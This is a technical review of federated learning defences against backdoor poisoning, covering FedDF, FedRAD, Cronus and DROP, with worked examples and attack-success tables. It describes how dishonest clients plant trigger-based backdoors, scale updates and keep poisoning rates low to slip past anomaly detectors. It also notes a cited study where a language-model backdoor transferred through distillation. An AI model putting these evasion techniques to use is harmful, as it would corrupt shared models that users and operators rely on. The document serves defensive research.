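# Knowledge distillation as a defence against poisoned updates in federated learning

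## Poisoned federated learning and what distillation can add

In federated learning, many parties, known as clients, train one machine-learning model without handing over their data. The clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which runs the process and merges the results into one shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. The method was meant for phones, which hold photos and typed text that would be useful for training image classifiers and keyboards. Most people would not want this data, which can include passwords, on a company's servers.

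In federated learning, the server merges models without seeing how clients trained them, so a few dishonest clients can plant hidden behaviour in the shared model. Most defences look for unusual contributions and discard them or reduce their influence. A smaller group uses knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate the outputs of others. The server uses distillation to estimate how an unpoisoned model would behave, then uses that estimate to repair the shared model or vet the clients' contributions.

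### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, typically for a few passes, and ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. It returns these, or just their difference from $w_t$; either counts as a client update. The server then takes a weighted mean,

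$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples the selected clients hold between them. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. Much of the security literature uses a plain mean instead, which comes to the same thing when clients hold equal amounts.

McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two small digit classifiers. The average had a lower loss than either classifier when both had started from the same parameters, but it was a bad model when they had started from different random ones. Federated averaging depends on this benefit of a shared starting point, since every client in a round begins from the same $w_t$.

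Nothing in the formula refers to the data. The server receives a list of possibly millions of numbers and cannot tell which examples produced it, or whether the client ran the prescribed training at all. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that some deployments hide even these numbers through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the combined updates, because a single update can leak a client's training data. A defence that compares clients, or uses their models one at a time, requires giving up that protection.

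In *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish data poisoning, where a client trains on doctored examples, from model poisoning, where it tampers with the parameters directly. Model poisoning is more powerful. Suppose ten clients have equal weight. An attacker can train a corrupted model and multiply its difference from $w_t$ by ten, which cancels the division by ten when the server averages the updates. Once the honest clients have little left to learn, the average is close to the attacker's model. In a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the attacker's task this way, compared with 400 using poisoned data alone. An update ten times too large is easy to spot if anyone can inspect it, so they also built a version that trains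 the attacker's model to stay within what an anomaly detector would accept.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's answer when an input carries a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, illustrate it with pictures of planes. Dishonest clients paste a small patch into the top-left corner of some of their plane pictures and relabel them as horses. Writing $\delta$ for the patch, the poisoned data are

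$$D_{\text{poisoned}} = \{(x+\delta,\; y_{\text{target}}) : (x,y)\in D_{\text{victim}}\},$$

where the victim class is "plane" and the target class is "horse". The clients mix these with their ordinary images and train as usual. The shared model goes on recognising planes, and calls a plane with the patch a horse.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a feature of the scene itself, such as a car's purple paint or racing stripe, rather than an added patch. Nobody has to alter an image to activate one, so an ordinary photograph that contains the feature can set it off.

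Judging a defence requires both main-task accuracy, the share of clean test inputs that the shared model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. In one test by Syros and colleagues, a defence called FLAME reduced attack success to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but accuracy fell to 10.00%, the same as random guessing. Because training may stop at any round, Syros and colleagues count an attack as consistent only if its success rate stays above a threshold in every round where accuracy is acceptable. Similarly, a defence that suppresses the backdoor in only some rounds is unreliable, since the final model may come from a round in which the backdoor still works.

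How hard the attack is to spot depends largely on two settings. The data poisoning rate is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples in a malicious client's data, which Syros and colleagues set at 1.25%, 2.5% and 5%. The malicious client ratio is the share of all clients that the attacker controls, which they set at 20% and 40%.

Honest clients also hold different data. If each client's data were a random sample of the whole, the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID), but one phone's photo album is not a random sample of everyone's photos. McMahan and colleagues call the setting non-IID when one client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all clients' data. Experimenters simulate this setting by dividing a dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the split is. Clients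 have nearly the same mix of classes at α = 100 and very different mixes at α = 1. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) notes that this variety helps attackers, since a server cannot easily tell a poisoned update from one that reflects unusual data.

### The usual defences and the quiet attack

Most established defences change how the server combines updates. Syros and colleagues tested seven of them against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. There were 50 clients, 20% of them dishonest, and half of the clients took part in each round. The client data were IID, which should favour the defences.

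| Defence | What it does | Attack success at 1.25% poisoning | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the plain mean of the updates | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of each parameter across clients instead of the mean | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages only the updates that lie closest to the majority | 86.0% | 98.6% |
| FLTrust | Trains a reference model on a small trusted dataset and favours updates that align with it | 90.4% | 98.1% |
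| FoolsGold | Cuts the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other too closely | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| FLAME | Clusters the updates, clips large ones and adds noise | 88.7% | 99.4% |
| FLARE | Compares the models' activations in the layer before the output and weights clients by the resulting trust score | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| FLIP | Has clients reconstruct likely triggers and train against them, and refuses low-confidence inputs | 53.4% | 48.8% |

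These figures somewhat favour the attacker, because Syros and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of local passes, and kept configurations where the undefended attack succeeded at least 85% of the time without hurting accuracy. The table comes from one of these configurations. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, FLAME held attack success to 5.0% at the lowest poisoning rate. A low poisoning rate doesn't fully explain the failures on CIFAR-10, since most of the defences failed there at 5% too. The rate did make the difference for FLARE, where attack success rose from 3.5% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 75.8% at 2.5% and 92.5% at 1.25%.

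A client with 1,000 clean images and a poisoning rate of 1.25% adds twelve or thirteen poisoned ones. If it trains in batches of 64, the average batch contains less than one poisoned image. Each gradient step therefore averages over mostly clean images, which move the parameters as an honest client's images would. The poisoned images have more effect than their number suggests, because the model initially misclassifies them and they produce large gradients. Even so, their contribution is small compared with the ordinary variation between clients, which hold different data and process it in a different order.

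A defence that measures distances between whole updates must then detect a deviation smaller than the spread among honest clients. If the server tightens its threshold, it will mostly catch honest updates, and under non-IID data these will often come from the clients with the rarest data. Low learning rates make detection even harder. Syros and colleagues found that they let the backdoor in with very little deviation from benign updates. This concealment weakens the attack only a little. Against an undefended server, dropping the rate from 5% to 1.25% reduced the attack's success by about thirteen percentage points.

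If the server cannot detect the backdoor from the models' parameters, it can use their outputs instead, as distillation does.

### How distillation works

A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that a trained model's small probabilities carry a good deal of information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A second model, called the student, picks up this information by learning to reproduce all the probabilities of the first model, called the teacher, rather than just the most likely label.

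The small probabilities are often too close to zero to influence training, so Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

At temperature $T=1$, three classes with logits 8, 4 and 0 have probabilities of about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At $T=4$ the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so a student can learn from the ranking of the two less likely classes. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student returns to $T=1$ afterwards.

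The student's loss measures how far its probabilities $p^s$ are from the teacher's $p^t$, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i p^t_i(x)\,\log\frac{p^t_i(x)}{p^s_i(x)}\Big],$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. At high temperatures, Hinton and colleagues showed, minimising this loss comes close to minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits, provided each set has a mean of zero. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match a large network's softened outputs. The large network itself made 67.

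Distillation suits a federated server for two reasons. The teacher supplies the targets, so the server can work with a modest set of unlabelled or even artificial images. The server can also use every client model as a teacher, by running the same input through all of them and averaging either their logits or their probabilities.

### Ten clients, two of them dishonest

Suppose the server holds ten client models, two of which carry the plane-to-horse backdoor, and consider only the classes plane, horse and ship. Given a clean picture of a plane, all ten models return logits of roughly (6, 1, 0). The two backdoored models do so because a loss of accuracy on clean inputs would draw attention to the attack. The average is the same, so a student that matches it will put about 99% probability on plane.

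When the patch is added, the eight honest models still return (6, 1, 0), while the two backdoored models return, say, (0, 8, 0). The two groups differ only on inputs with the patch. If the server trains the student only on clean pictures, the targets contain no information about the patch. The loss is an average over the training inputs, so it has no term that rewards the student for answering "horse" on a patched picture.

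Federated averaging has no comparable filter. It mixes the two backdoored sets of parameters into the shared model with a combined weight of one fifth, along with whatever they encode. Distillation transfers behaviour rather than parameters, and mainly the behaviour that the chosen inputs elicit.

An honest majority also gives some protection if a triggered picture slips into the teaching set. The averaged logits are then (4.8, 2.4, 0), which still gives plane a probability of 91%. This protection is weaker than a vote, because a backdoored model can return an arbitrarily large logit. If both backdoored models give "horse" a logit above 20, the average favours horse. Averaging probabilities instead of logits caps their combined influence at one fifth.

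The example is simpler than practice. With non-IID data, the predictions of a client that has very few ship images will differ from the other clients' predictions on ships, and the average will be a less distinct target.

The argument also has a gap, because a student that never sees the trigger may still learn about it from the teacher's outputs on other inputs. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to teach a digit classifier. After they corrected the student's bias against the class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities for other digits, such as a 2 that looked a little like a 3, had carried enough information. The teacher's outputs on ordinary photographs probably carry much less information about a trigger patch in the corner, because nothing in those photographs resembles it, but this needs to be tested.

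Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, tested distillation in a harsher setting than the federated one. Their only teacher was the backdoored model, so there was no honest majority to outvote it. They distilled it into a partly re-randomised copy of itself, using 2,500 clean, unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Across six kinds of attack, the mean success rate fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, and accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found the same on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Four standard triggers that worked more than 96% of the time in the teacher worked less than 1% of the time in a student taught on clean images. However, the paper's main subject, a backdoor built on patterns common in clean data, does survive distillation.

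### What the argument needs

The student must not inherit poisoned weights, so it should not start from the current shared model, even though that model performs well. If the shared model has a backdoor, its outputs on clean inputs already match those of the teachers. The loss and its gradients are therefore close to zero, and training barely changes the parameters that respond to the trigger.

Pang and colleagues dealt with this by replacing some of the copied weights with random ones, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the last large blocks. Concentrating the random weights in the early layers reduced mean attack success further, to 2.11%, but accuracy dropped to 86.30%. A student with no copied weights avoids the problem but has to learn everything again from whatever data the server has.

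Shared starting weights may also let a backdoor pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a language-model teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student built on the same base model, and trained only on number sequences from the teacher, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with male names. The effect is not dependable. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a backdoor that made the model refuse requests did not pass through unrelated data. Client models in a federation all start each round from one shared model, so a student that also starts from it meets the condition under which this transfer has appeared.

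The teaching inputs must also not resemble the trigger. Real, clean photographs of the right kind usually meet this condition, but substitutes may not. When Pang and colleagues cleaned a CIFAR-10 model with pictures of traffic signs, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image still worked 83.89% of the time, possibly because the signs' simple shapes activated it.

Artificial images can pass a backdoor from teacher to student. Many generators search for inputs on which the two disagree most, since those teach the student fastest. When only the teacher has a backdoor, those are the inputs that contain the trigger. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested a patch trigger that worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher. The attack succeeded 4.3% of the time in a student trained on clean images and 96.9% of the time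 in one trained on images from such a generator. *DHBE* (2023) explains more generally that a student that has to match its teacher over the whole input space will also match the backdoor, unless something restricts it.

Semantic triggers can break the condition even with real data, because a set of ordinary street photographs may well include a purple car. In that case, the server has to rely on the honest clients outvoting the malicious ones.

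### Two uses of a benign reference

Distillation gives the server a benign reference, an estimate of how an unpoisoned model would behave. The server can use this reference to replace or correct the shared model. It combines the updates, distils a student from the client models it still trusts, and sends the student out as the next shared model. DROP, proposed by Syros and colleagues, works this way after first filtering the clients, as does the method of Alharbi and colleagues. The server need not identify every attacker, because distillation may still remove a backdoor that gets through the filter. However, since every client receives the student, they all lose anything it fails to learn from its teachers.

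The server can instead use the reference to score each update before aggregation, and exclude or down-weight clients whose models differ from it. The shared model is still an average of client models, so a rough reference harms accuracy less. But a dishonest client that passes the check contributes its backdoor at full weight, and the round loses the data of any honest client that fails.

Scoring is also difficult because all ten models in the ten-client example agree on clean inputs. That agreement is why the student can escape the backdoor, but it also means that comparing outputs on clean inputs will hardly distinguish the two dishonest clients from the rest. To score updates against a quiet attack, the server needs inputs that activate the backdoor, or some other trace of it in the models, and must find them without knowing the trigger.

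## FedDF and FedRAD: distilling from clients before backdoors were the target

Distillation came into federated learning as a better way to merge models. Around 2020, researchers wanted to combine models from clients that held very different data or ran different networks, and a few also wanted training to work despite clients that openly sabotaged it. Two methods from this period, FedDF and FedRAD, already use many of the techniques found in later backdoor defences. Researchers later tested both against backdoors, which neither had addressed.

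### Averaging predictions instead of parameters

Federated averaging has trouble even when every client is honest. The server can average parameters only if all the models have the same structure, which rules out a federation where some devices run small networks and others run large ones. Non-IID data also cause trouble, because clients with different classes of data pull their models in different directions during local training, and the mean of the parameters may suit none of them. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020) showed in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* that averaging two models badly blurred the class boundaries in a toy task with three classes.

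Their method, FedDF (federated distillation fusion), leaves the clients' side of the round unchanged. The server averages the returned parameters as usual, but treats the result as the starting point for a student. It then takes a batch $d$ of unlabelled images, runs it through every client model, averages the logits and moves the student a small step towards them:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k\in S_t} f(w_{t+1}^k, d)\Big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(f(w,d)\big)\Big).$$

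Here $f$ gives a model's logits, $\sigma$ is the softmax function and $\eta$ is the step size. The server repeats this step up to 10,000 times, stopping early if validation accuracy hasn't improved for 1,000 steps. It then sends out the student as the next shared model. If clients use several architectures, the server keeps one student for each. Each student starts from the mean of the client models that share its architecture, but learns from the logits of all the clients' models.

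The images used for distillation can come from outside the clients' task. To train a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lin and colleagues used pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. Artificial images from a pre-trained generator worked about as well, but random noise did not. In one test, a set about half the size of a single client's data was enough to produce a reasonably good model.

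FedDF needed far fewer rounds than federated averaging. With 20 clients, 40% of them taking part in each round, and 40 local passes over the data, FedDF reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 20 rounds at α = 1, while federated averaging took 104. At α = 0.1, where the clients' data differ much more, FedDF reached 75% in 39 rounds, while federated averaging took 325.

The "robust" in the paper's title refers to this tolerance of uneven data and mixed architectures. In one experiment, some client networks came back from local training predicting at random, so Lin and colleagues dropped any model that did no better than chance on the server's validation data. Federated averaging ended at 78.34% accuracy with this filter and 7.52% without it. In a footnote, they suggest adapting techniques such as Krum to defend against attacks, but they go no further. A backdoored model would pass the filter easily,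 because it classifies clean images well.

The student's starting point is a more serious weakness if FedDF is used as a defence. Lin and colleagues found that starting from the current average gave higher accuracy than starting from the previous round's shared model, with 80.43% against 74.13% at α = 1 and 71.84% against 62.94% at α = 0.1. But a student that starts from the average inherits the attackers' parameters, and training it on clean images does little to remove any backdoor in those parameters. Starting from the previous round's model would not solve the problem if a backdoor had entered in an earlier round.

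FedBE, also from 2020, adds teachers by fitting a probability distribution to the client models and sampling more models from it, so the student learns from a Bayesian ensemble. Lin and colleagues tried this kind of sampling in their own set-up, adding ten sampled models to the client models, and accuracy at α = 1 rose only from 80.27% to 80.84%. The extra teachers offer no protection against an attacker, because the server fits the distribution to the models of dishonest clients as well as honest ones.

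### Cronus and the robust mean

A plain mean of logits has the flaw shown in the ten-client example, where two clients with large enough logits could decide the answer. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) had proposed a more robust way to combine predictions six months before FedDF.

Their case is that a model's predictions have far fewer dimensions than its parameters. For the robust estimates of the mean then common in federated learning, including the coordinate-wise median and Krum, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. An attacker can shift each of a million parameters by an amount too small to stand out and still move the model a long way. A prediction on CIFAR-10 has only ten numbers, so an attacker has much less room to hide a change.

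Clients in Cronus therefore never share parameters. Each trains alone for a while, then predicts class probabilities for a public set of unlabelled examples and sends only those predictions to the server. The server combines the predictions and returns the result as labels for the public data, and each client continues training on both its private data and the labelled public data. There is no single shared model, and each client's own model can have any architecture.

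The server combines the predictions for one public example at a time. It treats the clients' predictions as points, computes their mean and covariance, and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then removes the points farthest from the mean along that direction and repeats this on those that remain. In theory, the server stops when the variance is small in every direction. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues ran the filter twice, each time removing a share of clients equal to half the assumed fraction of attackers. Whoever runs the server therefore has to guess that fraction in advance.

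The filter works because an attacker cannot move a mean without adding variance. Suppose the honest predictions agree closely and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clients wants to shift the mean by a distance $s$. Those clients must place their predictions at a distance $s/\varepsilon$ from the honest ones, which adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,s^2}{\varepsilon}$$

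to the variance in that direction. A small group of attackers has to stand far out to have any effect, and standing far out gets it removed.

Chang and colleagues tested each aggregation rule with roughly the largest number of attackers it is supposed to tolerate, and recorded the most damaging attack they could find. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients.

| Method | Dishonest clients | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
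|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1 | 88.4% | 11.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 15 | 89.1% | 15.1% |
| Krum | 13 | 84.5% | 18.0% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 4 | 89.0% | 75.6% |
| Cronus | 15 | 80.1% | 78.0% |

Cronus lost about two points of accuracy when almost half the clients were dishonest. It started about eight points below federated averaging, though well above the 66.8% that clients achieved by training alone. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) later found a similar gap in robustness with cruder attacks. Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of clients sent noise, while a scheme that shared predictions lost little accuracy when 45% of clients returned random labels.

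All of the poisoning attacks in the Cronus experiments aimed to ruin accuracy, so they don't show how well Cronus resists backdoors. Cronus does block the most direct route for a backdoor, because a dishonest client's parameters never reach anyone else. A backdoor could spread only through predictions on public examples, and a stealthy attacker's predictions on clean examples match everyone else's. But most federations want one shared model, so they cannot use Cronus without changing it.

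### FedRAD: counting medians

*FedRAD* (federated robust adaptive distillation; Sturluson, Trew and colleagues, 2021) adds robust statistics to FedDF and keeps its single shared model. It replaces the mean with the median in the distillation targets, and also uses the median to weight each client's parameters.

The server runs its unlabelled images through all the client models. For each image $x$ and class $c$, it takes the median of the clients' logits,

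$$m_c(x)=\operatorname{median}_k\; z_{k,c}(x),$$

and notes which client supplied it. With an odd number of clients and no ties, exactly one did. A client's score $s_k$ is the share of all these medians that came from it. The server then averages the parameters, multiplying each client's usual weight by its score:

$$w=\frac{\sum_k n_k s_k\, w_{t+1}^k}{\sum_k n_k s_k}.$$

Finally, FedRAD distils as in FedDF. The student starts from this weighted average and learns to match the softmax probabilities of the median logits.

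In this example, five clients have equal amounts of data, and the input is a clean picture of a plane. Clients A to D are honest, and E returns extreme values.

| | Plane | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 6.1 | 1.0 | **0.1** |
| Client B | 5.7 | **1.2** | −0.1 |
| Client C | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Client D | **5.9** | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Client E | −40 | 60 | 20 |
| Mean | −3.2 | 12.9 | 4.0 |
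| Median | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The mean logits give "horse" a probability of more than 99.9%, so a FedDF student would learn to label this picture of a plane as a horse. The median logits give "plane" 98.8%. Making E's values a thousand times larger would greatly change the mean without affecting the median.

Clients A, B and D each supply one median, in bold. Client E supplies none, but neither does C, an honest client whose values happened to be slightly high, so one picture is too few to judge a client by. Over 1,000 pictures there are 3,000 medians, and if the honest clients are about equally good, each will supply roughly 750 of them while E supplies almost none. Each honest client then scores about 0.25 and E scores close to zero, so E contributes almost nothing to the averaged parameters.

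This protection lasts only while most clients are honest. If three of the five clients returned extreme values in the same direction, the medians would come from those three. The attackers would then get higher scores, and the student would learn from their logits.

Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against two kinds of malicious client. One sent noise, and the other trained on data with every label set to 0. Both attacks make a client's model misclassify ordinary images. When shown a 7, a model that answers 0 to everything will return an unusually high logit for 0 and an unusually low one for 7, so it will rarely supply the median for either. In the MNIST tests, malicious clients' logits were the median less often than those of honest clients.

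### Why the score misses a quiet backdoor

FedRAD scores clients on clean images, where a backdoored model behaves normally. Client E in the example could instead be a backdoored model that returns (6.0, 1.1, 0.0) for the same picture. These values are sensible and fall in the middle of the other clients' values for all three classes, so E would supply every median.

Across many pictures, a backdoored model that is otherwise ordinary would supply about a fifth of the medians and keep about a fifth of the weight, as it would in plain federated averaging. It could even get more, because the score rewards clients for being typical, whether or not they are honest. Under non-IID data, honest clients with unusual classes are likely to lose weight, while a backdoored client with an ordinary mix of classes loses none.

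On images containing the trigger, E's outputs would differ from the other clients', and the median outputs would still be highest for "plane", but the server does not know the trigger. The student therefore starts from an average that includes E's parameters at full weight, then trains on clean images, where E's predictions match the other clients'.

Experiments with backdoors support this reasoning. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested three backdoor attacks with 4 dishonest clients out of 20. On CIFAR-10, all three succeeded against both FedDF and FedRAD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, one persisted and the other two faded as training went on. Without any attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.70% for federated averaging, 70.03% for FedDF and 68.55% for FedRAD. FedDF did not show the advantage that Lin and colleagues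 had reported, perhaps because clients made only two local passes over their data per round, and Lin and colleagues had found the advantage consistent only when clients trained for much longer.

In 2025, Alharbi and colleagues used FedDF, FedBE and FedRAD as baselines for their own defence and found that backdoors got through all three on non-IID data. On IID data, the baselines showed some resistance when only 20% of clients were dishonest. The attackers put triggers into half of their training data, which made them far less stealthy than the 1.25% attack that defeated most of the usual defences. Alharbi and colleagues attribute the failures to distilling from every client without first analysing outliers. This explanation fits FedDF and FedBE, but FedRAD does look for outliers. It checks predictions on clean images, where a backdoored model need not be an outlier.

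## DROP, first part: clustering updates and tracking client activity

DROP, which Syros and colleagues published in February 2025 and revised that April, looks for outliers in the clients' parameters, whereas FedRAD looks for them in the clients' predictions. DROP removes these outliers before distillation. Most of the usual defences also compare parameters, and they miss stealthy attacks. Syros and colleagues therefore expect the comparison to catch only attackers with high data poisoning rates. They also track each client's past behaviour, for rounds in which the comparison goes wrong, and rely on distillation to counter the stealthiest attacks.

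A round begins as in federated averaging. When the clients return their models, the server sorts them into two clusters and flags every client in the smaller one. It then updates a penalty score for each client in the round and removes any client in the larger cluster whose score is too high. The server averages the models that remain. In some rounds, it also distils a cleaned model, using the remaining clients as teachers, before sending out the result.

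Syros and colleagues also tested DROPlet, a lighter version that leaves out the distillation. Its results show how well clustering and tracking work on their own.

### Sorting the updates

Agglomerative clustering starts with each update in a cluster of its own and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. DROP measures closeness by Ward linkage, which is the amount by which a merger would increase the spread of updates within clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $|A|$ and $|B|$ members and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the cost of merging is

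$$d(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 .$$

Real updates have millions of coordinates, but the procedure is the same with one. Suppose five clients return the values A = 0, B = 1, C = 3, D = 9 and E = 11. At each step, the server joins the two clusters that least increase the total squared distance between updates and their cluster means. For two single updates, the increase is half their squared distance, so the server first joins A and B, for an increase of 0.5. Their mean is 0.5, and joining C to them would give an increase of ⅔ × 2.5², or about 4.2, so the server next joins D and E, for an increase of only 2. It then joins C to A and B, because joining C to D and E would give an increase of about 32.7. Two clusters remain, and the server stops and flags D and E.

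The linkage value for joining the last two clusters would have been about 90, which is good evidence that they are separate. DROP stops at two clusters however small this value is. If all five clients were honest and D and E returned 4 and 6, the server would put A and B in one cluster and C, D and E in the other, and flag A and B. The server therefore flags some clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking. Syros and colleagues prefer agglomerative clustering to k-means partly because it does not require the number of clusters in advance, but they fix the number at two.

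The formula also gives an idea of how subtle an attack must be to escape detection. Suppose honest updates differ only by independent random noise, and let $V$ be the expected squared distance of one update from their common mean. The mean of a cluster of $a$ updates then has an expected squared error of $V/a$, so the means of two clusters with $a$ and $b$ members are an expected squared distance of $V/a + V/b$ apart. Multiplying this by $ab/(a+b)$ gives $V$, whatever the cluster sizes. Without an attack, the formula therefore gives roughly the same value for every merger, and chance largely decides which clients end up in the smaller cluster.

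Now suppose the backdoor shifts every malicious update by the same distance $s$. Merging a cluster of $h$ honest updates with one of $m$ malicious updates has an expected cost of

$$V+\frac{hm}{h+m}\,s^2 .$$

When 20% of clients are malicious, a CIFAR-10 round has on average 20 honest and 5 malicious clients. The shift adds $4s^2$ to the cost of merging these two groups, but only $s^2/2$ to the cost of merging one honest and one malicious update. Clustering starts with single updates, where the shift makes the least difference, and never splits a cluster once it has formed. If $s^2$ is small compared with the random variation in merging costs, honest and malicious updates join early and stay together. A lower poisoning rate makes $s$ smaller, and non-IID data make the variation larger.

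### The penalty score

Each client $c$ starts with a score $\pi(c)$ of zero. When it takes part in a round, the server updates the score according to the cluster it landed in:

$$\pi(c) \leftarrow \begin{cases}\pi(c)+p & \text{if clustering flags the client,}\\ \max(0,\;\pi(c)-r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The floor at zero prevents a malicious client from using a long period of good behaviour to offset a later attack.

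Honest clients get flags too, so their scores have to come down again. Let $q$ be the share of a client's rounds in which clustering flags it. While the score is well above zero, it changes by $qp-(1-q)r$ per round on average. It therefore tends back to zero only if

$$q<\frac{r}{p+r}.$$

With $p=2$ and $r=1$, the limit is one third. If clustering flags a client in 20% of its rounds, its score falls by an average of 0.4 per round until it reaches zero. If clustering flags the client in half of its rounds, the score rises by an average of 0.5 per round and reaches about 50 after a hundred rounds.

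How a score affects a client is less clear. In their text, Syros and colleagues exclude any client with a score above zero from the average, and suggest an optional permanent ban above some threshold. Their pseudocode removes a client only when its score reaches a threshold.

The two rules treat honest clients very differently. Under the stricter one, with $p=2$ and $r=1$, a single false flag raises a client's score from 0 to 2. The next round without a flag lowers the score to 1, so the server still excludes the client, which returns only in the round after that. Suppose clustering wrongly flags the client with probability $q$, independently in each round. In the long run, the score's average rise of $2q$ per round must equal its average fall. The score falls by 1 in each unflagged round that the client enters with a positive score, so it is positive in a share $2q/(1-q)$ of the client's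 rounds. A client wrongly flagged 20% of the time would therefore be excluded half the time.

With a threshold of 10, the server would exclude the same honest client only about 1% of the time, not counting the rounds when clustering flags it. But a malicious client that clustering flags in 90% of its rounds would take about six rounds to reach the threshold, and any poisoned update that clustering missed before then would enter the average. A permanent ban at the same threshold would eventually exclude the honest client too.

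The paper does not give values for $p$, $r$ or the threshold, although its appendix lists the settings for distillation. Readers therefore cannot work out from the paper how long an honest client stays excluded after being wrongly flagged.

### How often attackers outnumber honest clients

Syros and colleagues introduced tracking because the server draws clients at random, so even if only 40% of all clients are malicious, they will sometimes be the majority in a round. The smaller cluster then contains the honest clients, and a server that relied on clustering alone would discard them and average only malicious updates. One such round could be enough to plant the backdoor. Some earlier evaluations avoided this problem. The tests of FLIP, for example, used exactly four malicious clients among the ten in each round.

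To estimate how often this happens, Syros and colleagues let $\rho$ be the malicious client ratio, $C$ the number of clients in a round and $M$ the number of malicious ones among them. They give the bound

$$P\!\left(M\ge \tfrac{C}{2}\right)\;\ge\;1-\big(4\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{C/2}.$$

With 20 clients per round and $\rho=0.4$, the right-hand side is $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 0.34. The DROP paper concludes that malicious clients will be the majority in about a third of rounds.

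The inequality is wrong. If no clients are malicious, $\rho$ is zero and the right-hand side is 1, so malicious clients would be certain to make up at least half of every round. At $\rho=0.4$ the supposed minimum also rises with the number of clients per round, to 98% for 200 clients, although larger samples make a malicious majority less likely, as Syros and colleagues themselves point out. The mistake lies in how they use a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the chance that a random count strays far from its average. Here the correct limit is

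$$P\!\left(M\ge \tfrac{C}{2}\right)\;\le\;\big(4\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{C/2},$$

which comes to about 66% in the example. They subtracted the limit from one and treated the result as a minimum.

Nobody needs a bound for numbers this small, because the exact chances are easy to calculate:

| How the server draws 20 clients, 40% malicious | More than half malicious | At least half malicious |
|---|---|---|
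| Independent draws (binomial) | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| Without replacement from 100 clients | 10.2% | 22.1% |

A real server draws clients without replacement, so it never picks the same one twice in a round. Malicious clients then outnumber honest ones in about one round in ten, and the two groups are the same size in another 12% of rounds.

The risk was lower still in most of the paper's own experiments. With 40% of clients malicious, the chance of a malicious majority in each round was about 7.4% on CIFAR-10, where the server drew 25 of 50 clients. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied set of photographs in the same ten classes, the server drew 30 of 150 clients and the chance was 7.3%. On EMNIST, it drew 50 of 100 and the chance was 1.2%. With 20% malicious, a majority was impossible on CIFAR-10 because only ten of the 50 clients were malicious.

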